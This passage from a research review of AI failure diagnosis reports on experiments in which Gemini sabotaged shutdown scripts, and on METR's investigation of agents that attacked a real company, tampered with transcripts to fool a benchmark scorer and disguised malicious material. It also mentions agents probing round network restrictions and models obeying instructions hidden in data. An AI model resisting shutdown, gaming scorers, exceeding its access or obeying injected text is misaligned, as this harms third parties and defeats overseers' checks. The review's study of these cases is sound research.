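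The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to answer both questions, and to assess whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the root causes.

### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that a situation is artificial. In the shutdown experiments, Gemini's reasoning often included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind used a language model to search for such doubts in the reasoning from non-compliant runs and checked a sample by hand. The doubts appeared in 33% of these runs under the original instructions and in 89% after the advance warning.

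Gemini disobeyed in about 930 runs under the original instructions and about 160 after the warning, so the number of runs in which it was both suspicious and disobedient fell from roughly 310 to 140. The higher percentage therefore doesn't mean the warning made Gemini more suspicious overall. These figures cover only runs in which Gemini disobeyed. If it was just as suspicious when it complied, suspicion may have had little to do with the disobedience.

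If suspicion did matter, it would weaken the evidence on both sides. A model that regards the shutdown as a puzzle may sabotage the script because it thinks this is the solution, or comply because it thinks the test is about obedience. The threat of deletion tests a survival motive only if the model believes the threat. To measure the effect of suspicion, researchers would have to keep the conflict between task and shutdown the same and vary how artificial the situation looks.

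The Hugging Face agents recognised that they were being tested, since they constantly discussed how to fool the test's scorer, but the company they attacked was real. A model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere, yet what it does during the test can still cause harm. In this case, the agents' ideas about the test seem to have contributed to the attack.

### When stated reasons are not the real ones

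Much of the evidence about motives comes from the reasoning that models write before they act. This text can be an incomplete or misleading account of what caused the action. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used it to form a hypothesis, which they then tested by changing the instructions. METR had to rely on the text much more.

In the METR transcripts, agents sometimes questioned whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A consideration can therefore appear in an agent's reasoning without much effect on its behaviour, and this might also be true of a stated motive.

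An action can also have a purpose that the reasoning barely mentions. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents reasoned about how to avoid detection by people. But some agents attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious material, apparently to keep it from being noticed. An analyst who relied on the reasoning would seldom use the label "deception", even though the descriptions give good grounds for it.

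How often a motive appears also depends on how strictly the analyst defines it. METR found that at least 20% of the agents clearly expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates used looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, and came to around 50%. In the cases METR saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to trick the automated scorer. Calling this "deception" without naming the target could lead readers to expect the agents to lie to people, for which the evidence was weaker.

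The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, but METR searched their written reasoning and found no sign that they had also tried to manipulate it to mislead readers. This makes the reasoning more credible as evidence, though even an honest account can leave out what drove an action.

### The case for motive labels

People who use motive labels argue that diagnosing each incident separately misses what the incidents have in common. The commenter on Google DeepMind's post expected the post's instructions to stop a model from resisting shutdown but not from, say, reporting its user to the government. Developers can't list every harmful action in a prompt. If one kind of reasoning leads to many such actions, it is more useful to measure how strong that reasoning is. The commenter expected it to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

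A motive label can therefore summarise behaviour in several settings and predict it in new ones. The events before the Hugging Face attack are an example. OpenAI describes an agent that in May 2026 received a spreadsheet task with links to files it could not reach. The task was effectively impossible, but the agent kept trying and looked for a way around its network restrictions. A few days later, another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a note asking other agents for it.

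Neither agent was taking a cybersecurity test. Someone who had summarised their behaviour as "will break rules to finish an impossible task" would have had reason to worry about a benchmark full of impossible tasks. OpenAI draws similar lessons in its report, where it names reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluations and warns that persistence can amplify misalignment. But the forecast about the benchmark is made in hindsight, and a fair test would need one recorded beforehand.

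The shutdown experiments tested predictions of this kind. If Gemini had a strong survival drive, it should have resisted deletion and still resisted after finishing its task, but it did neither. It complied once it had submitted its answers, as expected if it was driven to complete the task. That drive is also a motive, so the experiments are evidence for choosing motive labels carefully, not for abandoning them.

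Some labels are too broad to support such predictions. Fortune (2026) reported in April on University of California research into "peer preservation", in which models act to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating how people in their training data protect one another, might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or might feel something like solidarity with other AI systems. A general aversion to harm should also lead a model to protect a person whose work is about to be deleted, while solidarity with other AI systems should not.

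## Can a failure be traced through the network's internal computations?

The transcript of a wrong refund can't show whether the network failed to detect the date on the old policy or detected it but didn't use it. Even if both policies are in the agent's history, the network may also be biased towards $40 regardless of their contents.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for looking inside models because similar behaviour can come from giving relevant words too little weight, giving irrelevant words too much, or biases in the network's internal representations. Behavioural analysis is good at finding and sorting failures, but it often doesn't distinguish between these causes. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), published failure categories rarely come with evidence from inside the model.

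Behavioural experiments can remove some of the ambiguity. If the shop deleted both policies and the agent still wrote $40, a built-in bias would be a good explanation. It is harder to tell whether the network never registered the date or registered it but didn't use it. Asking the agent for the date wouldn't show which happened, because the question might make the network process a date it had skipped before.

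### From a failed answer to one wrong token

Contrastive attribution is a way to explain why a model wrote one token instead of another, which is a narrower question than why it failed. Tan and colleagues first look for the *target token*, the earliest token at which the answer goes wrong. They then choose a *contrast token*, an alternative that would have led to a correct answer. In the refund case these would be "40" and "80", if each is a single token.

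A *logit* is the raw score that a network gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The quantity to explain is the difference between two logits:

Δℓ = ℓ(target) − ℓ(contrast).

The target is e^Δℓ times as likely as the contrast token, where Δℓ is the target's logit minus the contrast token's. If the target "40" has a logit of 12 and the contrast token "80" has one of 10, the difference is 2, and "40" is about 7.4 times as likely. Tan and colleagues analyse only differences above 1, partly because rounding errors can shift a difference by about 0.5.

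*Layer-wise relevance propagation* divides Δℓ among the input tokens. The simplest case is a network that only multiplies and adds. Suppose Δℓ = 3a − 2b, where a = 1 comes from the old policy and b = 0.5 from the current one. The old policy has a relevance of 3 and the current policy a relevance of −1, which add up to Δℓ = 2. Positive relevance supports the wrong token, and negative relevance supports the alternative.

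Real networks also contain non-linear steps, so the method works backwards from Δℓ one layer at a time. At each step, it divides the relevance that has arrived among the values that fed into it, using rules that treat the non-linear parts as approximately linear. For an internal state h with components hₖ, the result is

R(h) = Σₖ hₖ · ∂Δℓ/∂hₖ,

where the rules modify how the computer calculates the derivatives. In the variant that Tan and colleagues use, AttnLRP, the relevances need not add up exactly to Δℓ.

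The output for the input tokens is a heat map over the prompt and the answer so far. If the heat map doesn't explain the error, Tan and colleagues build an *attribution graph*, which shows how relevance flows between internal states from layer to layer.

### Few failures qualify

Tan and colleagues collected 926 failures by Qwen3 models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. About 196 of the failures (21%) met the conditions for analysis.

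| Benchmark | What it tests | Failures | Qualified | Excluded for lack of a contrast token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | Agent tasks with long inputs | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

Most excluded cases failed the strict requirement that an alternative token recover a correct answer. On EvalPlus, the researchers could not identify a first wrong token in another 43.3% of cases. Other cases were excluded because the answer never ended or, on MATH, because the difference in logits was too small.

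The rescue requirement gives the remaining cases a solid behavioural basis, because replacing the token amounts to a counterfactual replay with one very small change. The models always chose their highest-scoring token when they produced the failures, so continuing from the original token should lead to the same failure, at least where the task's environment doesn't change. A rescue is therefore unlikely to be due to luck.

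But the requirement also selects an unusual kind of failure, in which the model could have succeeded by writing one token differently. It tends to exclude failures that combine several mistakes or come from a lack of ability. The percentages in the next part of the study therefore describe the qualifying cases, not failures in general.

Locating the target token is also less exact than the formula suggests. Four language models proposed a token for each failure, and people checked the proposals. On IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, at least two of the four models chose exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases. Agreement rose to 87% to 89% when tokens up to three positions apart counted as a match. But a neighbouring token has its own logits and heat map, so a near match doesn't guarantee a similar explanation.

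### What the attributions revealed

Annotators judged that the heat map alone was enough to explain most qualifying failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. Many MATH failures remained unexplained even after the researchers built a graph. In a further analysis of 57 cases from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, the heat map explained 34.

The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was too little weight on a relevant token. In one IFEval task, a user asks for a Shakespearean travel plan without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma, but it had negative relevance only in the larger Qwen3-4B.

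Too much weight on an irrelevant token was more common in programming and agent tasks. One EvalPlus problem asks for the even digits between a and b, where either number may be the larger. The small model starts its loop at a instead of at the smaller number. The heat map shows that an earlier "(a" in the prompt strongly supported this choice. The same "(a" had far less influence in Qwen3-8B.

An attribution graph can help when the heat map shows strong evidence for both the right and wrong tokens. In another task, the answer should have continued with an opening double angle bracket, but the model wrote "First", copying a word from its instructions. The logit difference was 5.25, so the wrong token was about 190 times as likely as the right one. The graph shows support for the bracket rising sharply at layer 16 and briefly overtaking "First". Additions at layers 18, 20 and 23 then put "First"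 ahead again.

No such account was available for a model that correctly calculated (1.0175)²⁰ as far as 1.4 but then wrote 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. Explaining this error would require finding out how the network calculated the power. Tan and colleagues had added up the relevance of all the components in each internal state, which is too coarse to show this. They suggest tracing individual neurons.

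Whether an attribution explains a failure depends partly on interpretation. Before discussing their categories, two annotators agreed on this in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of 34 EvalPlus cases. Tan and colleagues tried to group the 23 harder cases automatically by the structure of their graphs, but found no clearly separate groups.

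### Following a failure across models and training

Tan and colleagues then ran the IFEval failures of Qwen3-0.6B through the versions with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The larger models usually avoided the error, scoring the contrast token higher than the wrong one. The relevance of the instructions did not count against the wrong token in the smallest model, but clearly did in the larger ones. Where the error persisted, relevance hardly changed with model size.

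They followed a similar set of failures through the training of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model whose developers have released intermediate versions. The failures came from step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Relevance changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, mainly because the task description and the answer so far gave less support to the wrong token. Later reinforcement learning changed it only modestly.

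Tan and colleagues conclude that increasing a model's size and training it further genuinely improve how it weighs its input. Two features of the design weaken the evidence for this. First, relevance approximately adds up to Δℓ, so it has to become more negative somewhere when a model stops preferring the wrong token, and only the location of that change is new information. Second, Tan and colleagues selected cases in which one model, or one version of it, strongly preferred the wrong token. Almost any other model would prefer that token less on average, and the biggest drop would come immediately after the version used for selection, as it did here. Tracing failures of the larger model back to the smaller one would show how much of the change is due to this selection.

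### Why relevance to a token is not yet a mechanism

A relevance score depends on what the analyst asks. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) points out that a token in a model's answer is an output when the model writes it and an input for every later token. Suppose the refund agent has already written "you are entitled to half the price". Those words may receive most of the relevance for "40", and an engineer may conclude that the old policy hardly mattered, even though it could be the reason the agent wrote "half". Nguyen calls this mistake the *self-attribution fallacy*.

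Nguyen used a different attribution method on 120 general-knowledge questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. When Nguyen held the model's earlier tokens fixed and attributed the answer only to the prompt, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed.

The rankings also changed when Nguyen explained a token's probability, or the logarithm of that probability, instead of its logit. The contrastive formula avoids part of this problem. Log-probabilities differ from logits by a term that is the same for every token, and the term cancels when one subtracts one token's score from another's:

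log p(target) − log p(contrast) = ℓ(target) − ℓ(contrast).

Which tokens rank as most relevant depends partly on the choice of contrast token. When Tan and colleagues tried three other contrast tokens in each of 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten most relevant tokens stayed the same.

Tan and colleagues also tested their attributions by intervening on the input. In 60 failures, they masked the tokens with the most relevance, one at a time, until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This always worked and took an average of 1.7 tokens, compared with 3.7 for a simpler gradient-based method. The method therefore finds input tokens that affect the model's preference. However, a model that stops preferring the wrong token doesn't necessarily prefer the right one, and they report no comparison with masking randomly chosen tokens.

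Masking also can't test the most common diagnosis, that the model gave too little weight to a word. Deleting other words doesn't show whether giving too little weight to "commas" caused the failure. Testing this would require strengthening the influence of "commas" inside the network and checking whether the comma disappears.

Even a successful experiment of this kind would leave the mechanism partly unexplained. Low relevance for "commas" could mean that the network never represented the ban, or that it represented the ban but later layers didn't use it. Machamer and colleagues would require an account of the activity at each step, whereas a relevance score measures only the size of a contribution and doesn't show what the network computed.

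### Explaining a robot's failure with named features

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) attaches meanings to the internal quantities of networks that choose a robot arm's movements from a camera image and a written instruction. When the gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the network got the bowl's position wrong or closed the gripper too early.

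The method MIND uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions, or *features*, from a large dictionary. For the policy OpenVLA, the dictionary has 16,384 features, of which 40 to 50 are active at a time. MIND names a feature after a concept, such as "gripper about to close", only if the concept is true at least 90% of the times the feature is active. The name must also pass this test on attempts that MIND didn't use to choose it.

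At each moment, MIND records whether each named feature is active, how often it has been active over three recent periods, and how often it has switched on or off. A simple statistical model combines these numbers zⱼ into a failure score s, and learns the weights wⱼ from earlier successes and failures. Because the score is a weighted sum, its distance from the average score s̄ in successful attempts splits exactly:

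s − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ).

Here z̄ⱼ is the average of each number in successful attempts. A failed attempt to pick up a bowl might look like this:

| Recent activity of the feature (invented figures) | Weight | Now | Average in successes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper about to close | +2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +1.0 |
| Bowl grasped | −3 | 0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Arm approaching the bowl | −1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
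| Total | | | | +2.4 |

In Ahmed and colleagues' example, the two largest contributions also come from "gripper about to close" and "bowl grasped". The first feature was active while "gripper near the bowl" was still inactive, and the second never became active. MIND's explanation is therefore that the network prepared to close the gripper before representing the bowl as within reach.

A real attempt with OpenVLA gave a less clear result. The alarm came 32 steps after the attempt had started to go wrong. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30%, but the largest share, 32%, came from the inactivity of features that are normally active in every frame. Their inactivity doesn't identify a particular mistake.

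The split is exact for the score, but not necessarily for the failure. The robot's network never computes the score, and the score's weights only capture what tends to accompany failure. "Bowl grasped" will contribute heavily whenever the robot misses the bowl, whatever the reason. A feature that doesn't fire is also uncertain evidence that its concept is false, since the naming rule accepts features that fire in as few as 5% of the frames where their concept is true.

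### Testing the robot explanations

To test whether the named features affect the network's actions, Ahmed and colleagues held one feature at a time at a high value while a simulated robot moved. With OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92% for 12 of 14 arm-motion concepts. Unrelated features and random directions in the network's activations had almost no effect.

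In another policy, π₀.₅, the same intervention moved the arm the wrong way. Fixing the feature for movement in one direction at a high value reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The feature's name still accurately described when it was active, so a feature can reliably predict an action and still have the opposite effect when it is turned up. Directions found by probes trained on labelled examples had the same reversed relationship to the action, so the autoencoder did not cause the reversal.

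These experiments changed the arm's motion, but Ahmed and colleagues did not use them to rescue a failed attempt. None of the 14 concepts concerned the gripper, so the experiments did not test whether the attempt failed because the gripper closed too early. To test this directly, researchers could restart the failed attempt, suppress "gripper about to close" until "gripper near the bowl" becomes active, and count how often the robot picks up the bowl. Suppressing an unrelated feature would be the control.

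When the researchers refitted the failure score on resampled data, the leading concept usually stayed among the top three. A language model turned the record into a short note, and 85% to 89% of its answers about OpenVLA's grasping, holding, placing and movement matched the record. But it named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, while a simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the record's lack of concepts for the phases that distinguish one type of failure from another.

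### How many realistic failures can these methods reach?

Behaviour is ambiguous, but an internal method resolves the ambiguity only in the failures it can analyse. So far these are few, and they come from fairly small models. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harder this analysis becomes with an agent on live websites. The agent runs on a 7-billion-parameter model and receives a list of the actions available on each page. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it chose an action that wasn't on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist.

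Aghzal and colleagues could predict these errors from activations before the agent wrote anything. Adding a suitable direction to the activations corrected up to 85% of them but disrupted 7% of valid actions. An error counted as corrected if the new action existed on the page, whether or not it was the right one for the task. The direction lost much of its effect when they changed the layout of the action list, which suggests that it partly encoded the format.

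Finding the responsible parts of the network was less successful. Strengthening or weakening the best combination of components they tried corrected 8.9% of the errors. They also had difficulty building the matched pairs of runs that many internal methods need. When they removed the valid action the agent had chosen, the agent invented an action in only 38% of cases, and after a single step the two runs had diverged too far to compare. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar gap in a safety task, where a probe detected hazards almost perfectly but the best reported intervention corrected only 24% of the hazards the model had missed.

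Tan and colleagues think they could relax the rescue requirement, since different contrast tokens gave similar results in their small test. This would let them include many of the failures they had to leave out. But if no single token would have made the answer correct, explaining why the model chose one token over another may miss most of what went wrong. They propose comparing whole phrases or reasoning steps instead, so that the method can also handle errors that build up gradually.

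## Does each kind of failure have its own internal cause?

The shop files some of its agent's wrong refunds under "relied on an outdated document" and others under "wrong order number". These categories might reflect two separate faults inside the network or two effects of the same fault. Attribution has not yet settled such questions. For example, Tan and colleagues found no clearly separate groups when they sorted their harder cases by the structure of the attribution graphs. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, have a much older method. They compare what different patients can and can't do, and infer which abilities depend on separate parts.

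### What a double dissociation shows

Suppose one patient can read irregular words such as "yacht" aloud but not invented words such as "blint", while a second patient reads "blint" easily but mispronounces "yacht". Neuropsychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation*. The first case alone might only mean that invented words are harder, but difficulty can't explain both cases.

This double dissociation rules out the possibility that both abilities depend on a single resource, with scores that never fall as the resource increases. Suppose they did, and the two patients had amounts r₁ and r₂, with scores f(r) for irregular words and g(r) for invented words. The first patient reads irregular words better, so f(r₁) > f(r₂), which means r₁ > r₂. Then g(r₁) must be at least as high as g(r₂), but the first patient is worse at invented words. The two abilities must therefore depend on more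 than one resource of this kind. Neuropsychologists often go further and infer that the mind has a separate component for each ability.

That inference depends on assumptions that Alfonso Caramazza set out in 1986. Healthy people must share the same basic mental organisation, and damage must impair parts of it without creating new ones. The first is easy to satisfy with a language model, because researchers can damage many copies of the same network. The second is less certain, because damage may put a network into states it never enters when intact.

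Even when the assumptions hold, separate abilities need not have separate components. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, trained a network to read words. Damage to one set of connections mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, and severe damage to another set mainly impaired its reading of concrete words, although neither set was devoted to one kind of word.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested lesion methods on a system that people fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers, disabled its transistors one at a time, and checked whether three video games still started. Some transistors were essential for only one game. These transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need, but a lesion researcher might conclude that one of them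 is a "Donkey Kong transistor".

The lesions established a causal fact in Woodward's sense, since disabling the transistor stops the game, but they did not show what the transistor does. Narrower tasks might have helped, because researchers could learn more about an adder from a program that only adds numbers than from a game. Failure categories such as "outdated document" are more like the games, because many different operations could contribute to each.

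Another problem is that the argument about a single resource assumes that more damage never improves performance, but a particular type of error can become more common and then rarer as damage increases.

| Damage (invented figures) | Correct | Related word ("dog" for "cat") | Nonsense word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Severe | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The two patients have the same kind of damage in different amounts, but their errors look like a double dissociation. The mildly damaged patient makes many related-word errors and few nonsense words, and the severely damaged patient does the opposite.

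### Damaging a model that names pictures

In two studies from 2026, researchers damaged a language model and compared its errors with those of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The first, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), used a standard naming test of 175 pictures that 278 people with aphasia had taken. The test classifies each response as correct or as one of six types of error.

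| Type of error | Meaning | Example for a picture of a butterfly |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Real word with a related meaning | "moth" |
| Formal | Real word with a similar sound | "buttercup" |
| Mixed | Similar in both meaning and sound | "dragonfly" |
| Unrelated | Real word with neither similarity | "table" |
| Neologism | Invented word | "flitterfly" |
| No response | No name, or a description instead | (silence) |

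The model, LLaVA 1.6, passes an image through a vision network and then through a language model with 40 layers. Yang and colleagues left the vision network intact and damaged one layer of the language model at a time. They picked between 10% and 100% of the layer's units at random and changed each weight w attached to them to

w′ = w(1 + ε),

where ε is a random number with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. This is heavy damage. Even the lowest noise level reverses the sign of about 18% of the affected weights, and the highest reverses about 31%.

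The experiment covered 4,000 combinations of layer, proportion and noise level, with 50 random draws for each. Each damaged model was tested on the 158 pictures that the intact model had named correctly, and a trained classifier sorted its responses.

Accuracy fell from 96.5% under the mildest damage to 0.6% under the heaviest. As damage to the late layers (30 to 39) increased, correct answers were replaced first by semantic errors and then by neologisms. Damage to the first ten layers quickly led to neologisms and missing responses. When half of a layer's units were damaged, semantic errors came mainly from layers 17 to 29. The paper describes the heaviest damage inconsistently. In one passage missing responses dominate, while in another they peak at intermediate damage and then decline as neologisms increase.

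The different results for early and late layers suggest that the location of damage matters as well as the amount, but early damage may just be more severe because it also disrupts every later layer. Average accuracy was 20% when the first layer was damaged and 72% when the last was. A clearer test would compare early and late damage at settings that leave the same number of answers correct. If the types of error still differed, severity alone could not explain the difference.

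Six of the seven categories appeared about as often as they do in patients, but formal errors were rarer. They made up at most 3.5% of responses when averaged over all layers and 8.4% at the most susceptible layer, compared with an average of 38% among patients who make mainly formal errors. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model does not organise its vocabulary by sound. Damage can make it produce a nonsense word that resembles the target, but it cannot easily produce a real word that sounds similar.

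They also searched 200,000 damaged models for one that matched each patient. For 97.8% of patients, they found a model that agreed on at least six of the seven categories, within the variation expected when the same person takes the test twice. Having so many models to choose from makes this result less impressive. When they used the median result across the random draws instead of the best one, the figure was 55.8%.

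As a control, Yang and colleagues compared the damaged models with artificial profiles that combined realistic counts for each category independently. When they drew five of the 4,000 settings at random, an average of 34.9% of patients matched at least one of the five on six or more categories, compared with 25.8% for the artificial profiles. The damaged models therefore reproduce some of the pattern of which errors occur together. With a threshold of five categories, however, they did no better than the artificial profiles.

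Yang and colleagues state that matching outputs do not imply matching mechanisms. They also cite a 2026 study in which Roll, Kries and colleagues damaged five text-only models and reported that the symptoms were largely distinct from those of human aphasia.

### Failing on the same pictures

A damaged model could produce the same proportions of errors as a patient while failing on different pictures. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the errors picture by picture, using 165,375 responses from 88 patients. It splits neologisms into those that sound like the target word and those that don't, for a total of eight categories.

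LLaVA has no process for assembling a word from its sounds, so Yang and colleagues predicted that its formal errors and its neologisms, in the narrower sense, would not occur on the same pictures as the patients'. The results matched the prediction, with rank correlations of 0.11 and 0.08 for these categories, neither of them significant. For the other six categories, including correct answers, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.50. Yang and colleagues conclude that people use separate stages to choose a word by meaning and to assemble its sounds.

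The evidence for two stages is weaker than this division suggests. The first study had already shown that formal errors were unusual, so that part of the prediction was not entirely new. Nonwords that sound like the target also seem to involve assembling sounds, yet their correlation was 0.35. With damage to layer 19 alone, the correlation for formal errors reached 0.27, close to the 0.32 for semantic errors across all layers. However, picking the best of 40 layers inflates the first figure.

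The correlations between patients' and models' errors may arise simply because some pictures are hard to name. A picture of a stethoscope, for example, may cause more errors of several types in both patients and models, even if the errors have different causes. Excluding missing responses, Yang and colleagues found that the patients' most common type of error on a picture never matched the model's. The study is therefore better evidence that the same pictures are difficult for patients and models than that both fail for the same reasons.

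It is also only half of a double dissociation, because it removes one ability and looks for the errors that no longer match. For the other half, Yang and colleagues propose adding a component trained on the sounds of speech. If their account is right, the model's formal errors should then start to occur on the same pictures as the patients'.

### Separate kinds or points on a scale?

Yang and colleagues also measured how evenly the damaged model spread its probability over the roughly 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. One measure was *spectral flatness*, the geometric mean of the probabilities divided by their ordinary mean. With only two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have a flatness of 1, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

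The average flatness was 0.27 for correct answers, 0.39 for semantic and mixed errors, 0.59 for unrelated words, 0.65 for formal errors, 0.70 for missing responses, 0.75 for nonwords and 0.83 for neologisms. The types of response therefore range from those where the model strongly favors one word to those where it hardly favors any. Yang and colleagues describe the transition as smooth.

Kendell and Jablensky's standard is that separate kinds should have a "zone of rarity" between them, where few cases fall. Two groups can have different averages without such a gap, and semantic and mixed errors barely differ even on average. The shop would have the same problem if it divided wrong refunds into "slightly confused" and "very confused". Reviewers might apply both labels consistently even though they had chosen the boundary themselves.

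Errors that fall on a smooth scale may still have different causes. Flatness measures the final output, and damage in several places could make that output equally uncertain. To show that two types of error have different causes, researchers need an intervention that changes one without changing the other.

### Hallucination

A single label can also cover failures with different causes. For example, a language model *hallucinates* when it makes a fluent statement that is false or has no basis. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates cases where the model lacks the relevant knowledge from cases where it has the knowledge but answers wrongly.

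To tell the two kinds of hallucination apart, they first ask the model a question several times with an ordinary prompt. If it consistently answers correctly, they count it as knowing the answer. They then change the prompt, for instance by adding examples with wrong answers, and check whether the model makes a mistake. Probes could distinguish the two kinds from the model's activations. This fits with separate causes, but the probes may have detected only whether the model was familiar with the subject.

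This distinction matters when choosing a repair. If the model lacks a fact, supplying it should help. If the model has already learned the fact but a misleading prompt caused the error, changing the prompt may be enough.

Ignorance alone doesn't explain a hallucination, because the model could have said that it didn't know. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses between answering and declining. The researchers found features that promote refusal by default, and "known entity" features that suppress them when the model recognises a name. The model recognises Michael Jordan and answers when asked which sport he plays, but it declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

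The same mechanism may explain some natural mistakes. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he had not written. It apparently recognised his name well enough to suppress its refusal but could not recall a suitable paper.

Such a hallucination happens only when the model lacks a fact and also fails to refuse. Either supplying the fact or restoring the refusal would prevent it, so a successful repair doesn't show that the failure had a single cause. The same is true of the agent that read the old policy and skipped a final check. Neither supplying the fact nor restoring the refusal is likely to help a model that knows the answer but copies the wrong examples in its prompt.

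### Failing to read a fact or failing to use it

Researchers can also divide a failure by asking the model about the facts it needed. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) did this with 17 systems that choose an agent's next action from a list without writing out any reasoning, and with GPT-6.1, which reasons first. For each situation, they asked separately for the next action and for relevant facts, such as whether the previous action had succeeded.

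In the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions occurred in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. In customer-service tasks, Li and colleagues edited one field in a record so that the policy required a different action. Four of the systems answered every question about the edited records correctly but changed their action in only 22% to 57% of cases.

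This doesn't necessarily mean that the systems failed to use what they had read, because the questions may have left out an important fact. Li and colleagues give a way to check. Take all situations s that share the same correct answers to the questions, and let G(s) be the set of correct actions in each. The questions are sufficient only if

⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅,

meaning that at least one action is correct in all of those situations. Suppose the shop asks its agent which policy is current and how long ago the customer bought the goods, but not what they cost. An $80 purchase and a $100 purchase can have the same answers, yet the correct refunds differ. The agent could answer both questions correctly and still misread the price.

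Li and colleagues therefore generated 1,200 situations in which the questions were sufficient. Each contained an ordered list of rules and a record, and the model had to use the record to work out which rule applied. JEV, a commercial model, and Clef, an open one, could both read the facts but often chose the wrong action, and different changes helped each model.

| Input | JEV's accuracy | Clef's accuracy |
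|---|---|---|
| Original record | 79% | 59% |
| Irrelevant facts removed | 87% | 92% |
| System's own answers to the factual questions added | 97% | 75% |

JEV improved more when its own answers were collected in one place, which suggests that it had trouble combining facts scattered through the record. Clef improved more when irrelevant facts were removed, which had often led it to choose the wrong action. GPT-6.1 did not improve when given its own answers, because most of its errors came from misreading a fact. These three problems could have looked the same to an observer who saw only the wrong actions.

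Some of the apparent errors in the broader study were not errors. Li and colleagues replayed the actions in three simulators. Among the actions marked wrong even though GPT-6.1 had read every fact correctly, between 34% and 96% were as good as the official answer. The generated situations avoid this problem because each has exactly one correct action.

Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, found a similar pattern in models that reason about images. In one test, a model saw a scene, read about two changes to it, and had to say how many objects of a certain kind there would be afterwards. In one example, the scene contained one cabinet and the text added two and then three more, so the answer was six. Qwen3.5-9B answered five, although it had correctly counted one cabinet in the scene when asked separately.

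This model counted the objects correctly in 100 of 160 cases but gave the wrong final number in 50 of those. When Zhang and Lu supplied the starting number, it solved all 50. The larger Qwen3.5-27B failed in only 11 of the 96 cases it had counted correctly, and supplying the number fixed all 11. The models always chose their highest-scoring token, so the fixes were not due to random sampling.

In a related test about the positions of objects, Qwen3.5-9B solved 11 of 47 problems without help and 37 when the prompt stated the starting position. It solved only 9 when the prompt included the same position but marked it as irrelevant, so the words alone did not produce the improvement.

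Zhang and Lu caution that their results don't show that the model represented the starting state in the failed run but didn't use it. The separate counting question may have prompted a step that the model skipped in that run, just as asking the refund agent for the date on the policy might. They also tried to repair failures by inserting activations from runs that contained the starting information. At the two most promising places in the network, this fixed none of 17 failures. They conclude that they have not located a single faulty stage, and that the fault could lie in perceiving the scene, setting up the starting state, carrying out the changes or producing the answer.

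### Do the categories move together?

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) proposes a direct test of whether several kinds of failure share a cause. Raval and colleagues studied language models that explain the decisions of an automated electricity-grid controller. The models failed to notice false sensor readings, justified bad decisions, and sometimes followed instructions hidden in the data. Raval and colleagues suspect that all three failures occur because the models produce a plausible account without evaluating the situation.

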